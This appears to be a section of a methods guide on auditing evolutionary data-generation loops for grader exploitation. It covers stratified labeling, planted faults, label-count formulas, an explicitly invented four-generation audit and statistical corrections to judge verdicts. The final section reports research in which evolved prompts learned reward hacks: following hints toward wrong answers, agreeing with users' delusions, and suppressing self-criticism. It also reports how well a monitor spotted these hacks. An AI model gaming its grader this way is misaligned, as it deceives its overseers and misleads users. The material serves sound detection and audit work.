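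The top band should get more labels than its share of the candidates, because exploits collect there. A plain average of the labels would then overweight that band, so the team should multiply the fraction of labeled samples in each band that are good by that band's share of all candidates, and add up the results. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) show in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that this estimate is unbiased even if the score that defines the bands is unreliable, as long as the samples within each band are drawn at random.

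Oversampling a small band usually makes the overall estimate less precise. Choi and colleagues used bands of self-reported confidence to estimate a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark from 200 labels. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points when they took equal numbers of labels from each band, and 2.5 points when they took labels in proportion to band size.

The team can then plot the share of good samples against the grader score, with one curve per generation. If a curve bends down at the highest scores, the top-scoring samples are less likely to be good than those scored slightly lower. If the whole curve drops from one generation to the next, a sample that scores 9 is less likely to be good than one with the same score in the earlier generation.

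### Comparisons that isolate selection

Quality can also fall because mutation breaks samples. To separate the two causes, experts also label a random draw from the pool the grader selected from, as in Yang and Shi's test of hypotheses. Both groups come from the same generator and mutations, so the difference in quality between them is the effect of selection in that generation. The pool descends from earlier survivors, so measuring the total effect of selection requires a second loop that selects at random in every generation.

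A team can also easily have the same grader score the survivors again. If their average drops, part of the original score was luck. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) found that repeated scores for the same project differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. About half of the change from one round of revision to the next was within this noise.

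The team can also rescore samples from every generation with a grader that was never used in the loop. If the outside scores fall while the loop's scores rise, the team has an early warning of exploitation without needing human labels. If both rise, quality may have improved, or both graders may be overrating the same feature.

Alexander's test with planted errors shows that graders can agree on a high score for faulty work. Seven models from five developers graded one project and seven copies of it, each with a different error. The unchanged project averaged 95%. A copy with a wrong main finding averaged 92%, as did one whose tests checked nothing, and a copy that named the wrong data source averaged 93%. Only the copy with invented data lost many marks. Six graders gave it a zero, as the grading instructions explicitly required, while the seventh gave every copy 100%. At least four of the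 seven graders gave each of the other six faulty copies an average of 90% or more, though the test covered only one project.

The outside grader should also be unrelated to the generator. In Alexander's main experiment, models scored their own final projects about 9 points higher than other models did.

### Planted faults

Labels on survivors show how many bad samples got through, but not what share of bad samples the grader approves. To measure this false-accept rate, a team can add samples with known faults to the grading queue:

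1. Take samples from the current generation that experts have labeled good.
2. Plant one fault in each copy, such as a contradictory constraint, a missing fact, a false premise or a fluent wrong answer.
3. Check that each fault is really there and that the sample has no other.
4. Mix the copies, along with some unchanged samples, into the queue.
5. Record how many of each type pass, then remove them all before they can enter the dataset or become parents.

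The unchanged samples reveal false alarms, as in Ghafouri's hospital experiment. Using samples from the current generation also helps detect exploitation. If the grader and the types of fault stay the same but more faults pass each time, something in the newer samples is making the grader more lenient.

A language model can plant faults in large numbers, but the team has to check them. *FormalRx* (2026) describes a model that produced about 70,000 candidates by planting errors in formal versions of mathematical statements. A compiler and a second model rejected about a quarter of them, leaving 52,521.

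Planted faults tend to be easier to detect than real ones. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), a scoring system decides whether to withhold answers that a model obtained from a database. The system withheld 70% to 90% of the planted errors of the types that a language-model judge had to detect, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model actually produced. Even the 70% to 90% range overstates how well the system distinguished wrong answers from correct ones, because it also withheld at least a third of the unchanged correct answers. A planted-fault test is therefore more useful for comparing fault types and generations than for estimating how many real errors pass.

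Even a small manual check can show what kind of mistake a grader tends to make. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a check of 100 math verdicts from each of three older judges. The false-accept rates were 15% for Gemma 2, 4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and zero for GPT-4o, which instead rejected 10% of correct answers. Every mistake involved units, so a rule about units might have fixed most of them.

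### How many labels an audit needs

To estimate an error rate of p to within a margin of d, with 95% confidence, a team needs about

1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

random labels. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, this comes to about 456. Halving the margin to one point takes four times as many, or about 1,825.

If experts find no errors in 300 random samples, the team can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1%, 300 samples would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. A rarer exploit could still be present, and breeding could make it common later.

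Labeling a random sample provides little information about each type of error. At an error rate of 5%, 456 samples contain only about 23 bad ones. *Who Is the Regression About?* describes a similar problem, in which a model missed a feature in 55% of the postings that had it. Only 13% of postings had the feature, so a random sample of 250 would contain only about 18 misses. A team can avoid this shortage by planting faults. If a grader accepts 20 of 100 planted faults of one type, the 95% interval for its false-accept rate on that type is 13% to 29%.

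Checking every generation also increases the chance of a false alarm. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a single sample size chosen in advance, as *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out. A team that plans four checks can divide the 5% error allowance by four and use 98.75% intervals, which are about 27% wider than 95% intervals. If it does not know how many times it will check, it can use the more complicated intervals in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), which remain valid under repeated checks.

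Tracking diversity takes fewer human labels. The team can count surviving lineages from its records and have a model tag the same number of survivors in every generation, since a larger sample would contain more distinct tags even if the data were no more varied.

### An audit of four generations

In this invented audit, a pipeline starts with 2,000 seeds. Each generation produces 10,000 candidates, which the grader scores from 1 to 10, and keeps the 2,000 with the highest scores. Experts label 400 survivors and 400 candidates drawn at random from the full pool. The team also plants 400 faults and has a model tag 250 random survivors.

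| Generation | Survivors' grader score | Survivors' outside score | Good survivors | Good random draws | Planted faults accepted | Surviving lineages | Distinct tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 80% | 70% | 20% | 1,120 | 290 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 86% | 74% | 22% | 610 | 330 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 81% | 79% | 31% | 240 | 325 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 69% | 75% | 43% | 90 | 230 |

The margin of error for the difference between survivors and random draws is 7 to 8 points in every generation, with intervals adjusted for four checks.

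In generation 1, selection works. Survivors are good 10 points more often than random draws, which is more than the margin.

In generation 2, the advantage grows to 12 points, and the survivors are the best of the run. The pool has also improved, because its parents were selected. Nearly half of the remaining lineages die out, but the number of tags rises, so fewer lineages cover more topics.

In generation 3, both graders give higher scores, but the share of good survivors falls to 81%. That drop alone could be chance. However, the survivors' advantage over random draws also falls to 2 points, well within the margin, and the grader accepts 31% of the planted faults, up from 22%. The team used the same grader and the same types of fault, so something in the newer samples probably makes the grader accept more faults.

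In generation 4, both graders' average scores are at their highest, but the share of good survivors is 17 percentage points below its peak. The number of tags has also dropped by almost a third, so the data is less varied as well as worse. The fall in quality comes from the very top of the scale. Of the survivors that score 8, 80% are good, compared with 76% of those that score 9 and 53% of those that score 10.

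Those three groups make up 25%, 40% and 35% of the survivors. The experts labeled 100, 100 and 200 of them, taking more from the top group to examine it more closely. Weighting each group by its share of the survivors gives the 69% in the table, rather than the 65.5% that a plain average of the labels would give.

The team can use the audit to decide when to stop. It stops at the first generation whose survivors are not clearly better than random draws, and goes back to the last generation that passed. Here it stops after generation 3 and uses the data from generation 2. If it merges data across generations, it leaves out generation 3.

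Other rules would do worse in this example. Waiting for the grader score to level off would not stop the loop, and neither would the outside grader. Waiting for a clear fall in expert quality would allow a fourth generation. Requiring at least half of the lineages to survive would reject generation 2, the best one.

The recommended rule required 3,200 labels in this audit. With only 100 survivors and 100 random draws per generation, the margin would be about 14 points, and even the 12-point advantage in generation 2 would fail the test. The 86% is probably slightly too high because the team chose generation 2 for its good result. A fresh set of labels would correct this.

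### Correcting grader verdicts with a few human labels

Statistical methods can combine a small set of human labels with the grader's verdicts on the whole dataset. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. Let p be the share of all samples that the grader passes, a the share of good samples it passes, and c its false-accept rate. The true share of good samples is then

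(p − c)/(a − c).

People label a calibration set to estimate a, the share of good samples the grader passes, and c, the share of bad samples it passes. If the grader passes 84% of the dataset, a is 95% and c is 40%, the corrected share of good samples in the dataset is (0.84 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or 80%.

The method assumes that the human labels are right, that the grader passes more good samples than bad ones, and that a and c are the same in the calibration set as in the dataset. Unlike several other corrections, it allows the share of good samples to differ between the two.

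The uncertainty comes from both sets. With n samples in the dataset and m₁ good and m₀ bad samples in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected share θ is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + θ²a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²c(1 − c)/m₀] / (a − c)².

For a dataset of 10,000 samples and a calibration set of 100 good and 100 bad samples, the example's 95% margin of error is about 7 points. If people labeled 200 random samples from the dataset without using the grader, the margin would be 5.5 points. The corrected estimate is less precise because this grader does not distinguish good from bad samples well enough.

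The correction often fails to save human labels. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of an answering model with a judge on a text benchmark. Even under ideal conditions, the correction saved labels in only six pairings, and it saved none on a second benchmark, which included images. Lee and colleagues evaluated seven judges on a benchmark of human preferences, and none was accurate enough to save labels, though one did on an easier benchmark.

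Exploitation also violates the method's main assumption, which is a more serious problem for evolutionary pipelines. Suppose the share of good samples falls from 80% to 60% over several generations, while the false-accept rate rises from 40% to 70%. The grader's pass rate rises only from 84% to 85%. A team that still uses the calibration labels from the first generation would estimate that 82% of the samples are good and conclude that quality had improved slightly.

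*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar reversal in real data. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than another on biology questions, but the judges were much worse at catching one model's wrong answers than the other's. When Fiedler corrected the results using the same calibration labels for both models, the better model appeared to be 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with another. Both 95% intervals excluded the true difference, and the uncorrected verdicts were closer to it.

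The team should therefore label new samples in every generation. With these, it can use a simpler correction from prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that adjust model predictions with a few true labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula:

corrected share = grader's pass rate − average overrating in the labeled sample.

If the grader passes 87% of the labeled samples and experts approve 62% of the same samples, the grader's pass rate is 25 percentage points too high. Subtracting 25 points from the grader's 85% pass rate for the whole generation gives a corrected share of 60%. This correction does not assume a stable false-accept rate, but it does require the labeled samples to be a random draw from the same generation. A team that oversampled the top band would have to weight the samples first.

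### Reading the exploit in an evolved prompt

When a loop evolves a prompt, a team may be able to find the exploit by reading the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested this in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* with GEPA, an evolutionary method in which a strong model rewrites a prompt after seeing scored attempts. They deliberately used flawed rewards that allowed reward hacking, which means raising the score through a loophole instead of doing the task well.

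In the first setting, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint at a wrong answer, and following the hint earned a higher reward. In the second, users described delusional beliefs, and agreeing with users who trusted AI uncritically earned a higher reward. In the third, a model built chains of linked words and was supposed to criticize its own work, but the grader rejected more chains when it read the criticism.

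A language-model monitor then read the evolved prompts and flagged those that described the exploit. The hacking rate is the share of cases in which the model hacked, counting only cases where it had the opportunity.

| Setting | Hacking rate with the highest-scoring prompts | Flagged prompts with a hacking rate of at least 40% | Prompts with a hacking rate of 20% or less that the monitor flagged |
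|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions | 94–100% | 85% | 54% |
| Delusional beliefs | 92% | 78% | 4% |
| Word chains | 92% | 87% | 5% |

Many of the false alarms for hinted questions were prompts that did describe the exploit, but that the model did not reliably follow.

The prompts often stated the exploits bluntly. The best prompt for word chains included the instruction "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer." Among word-chain prompts that led to frequent hacking, the monitor found the exploit in the prompt for 93% of the hacked responses. When Biddulph and Carroll instead trained the model's weights with reinforcement learning, the monitor found the exploit in the written reasoning for only 1%.

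The 93% comes from runs in which the optimizer had been told to look for exploits. Only one ordinary run reached a similar hacking rate on word chains, and the monitor's figure for that run was 32%. The experiments also used exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning about them, which makes monitoring the reasoning unusually hard.

Reading the evolved prompt should suit a method such as Auto Evol-Instruct, where one prompt shapes the whole dataset, though a reader might not recognize the harm. The harness that damaged Yang and Shi's hypotheses contained a ban on claims that experts find obvious, which could pass for sensible advice. In the word-chain setting, a model that was told the exploit and removed it from the prompts reduced hacking from 47% to 25%. When given only a general definition of hacking, the model reduced the rate only to 43%.

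An evolved prompt may also omit an exploit that the generator already uses without instructions. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticized itself, so the prompts did not need to forbid self-criticism. An earlier account of the study, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, suggests starting with a model that does not already hack. If a generator already pads its answers, a data pipeline can select for padding even when the rewriting prompt contains no instruction to pad.

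Pipelines that evolve samples, such as Genetic Instruct, produce no single evolved text for a team to read. The team could instead run a prompt optimizer against the same grader and instruct it to look for exploits. The resulting prompts may describe exploits, which the team could plant in the grading queue to measure how often they pass. Biddulph and Carroll propose using a prompt optimizer this way to find flaws in reinforcement learning rewards, but they did not test it on data generation. Each of their runs used about 1,000 scored attempts, far fewer than a large pipeline makes.
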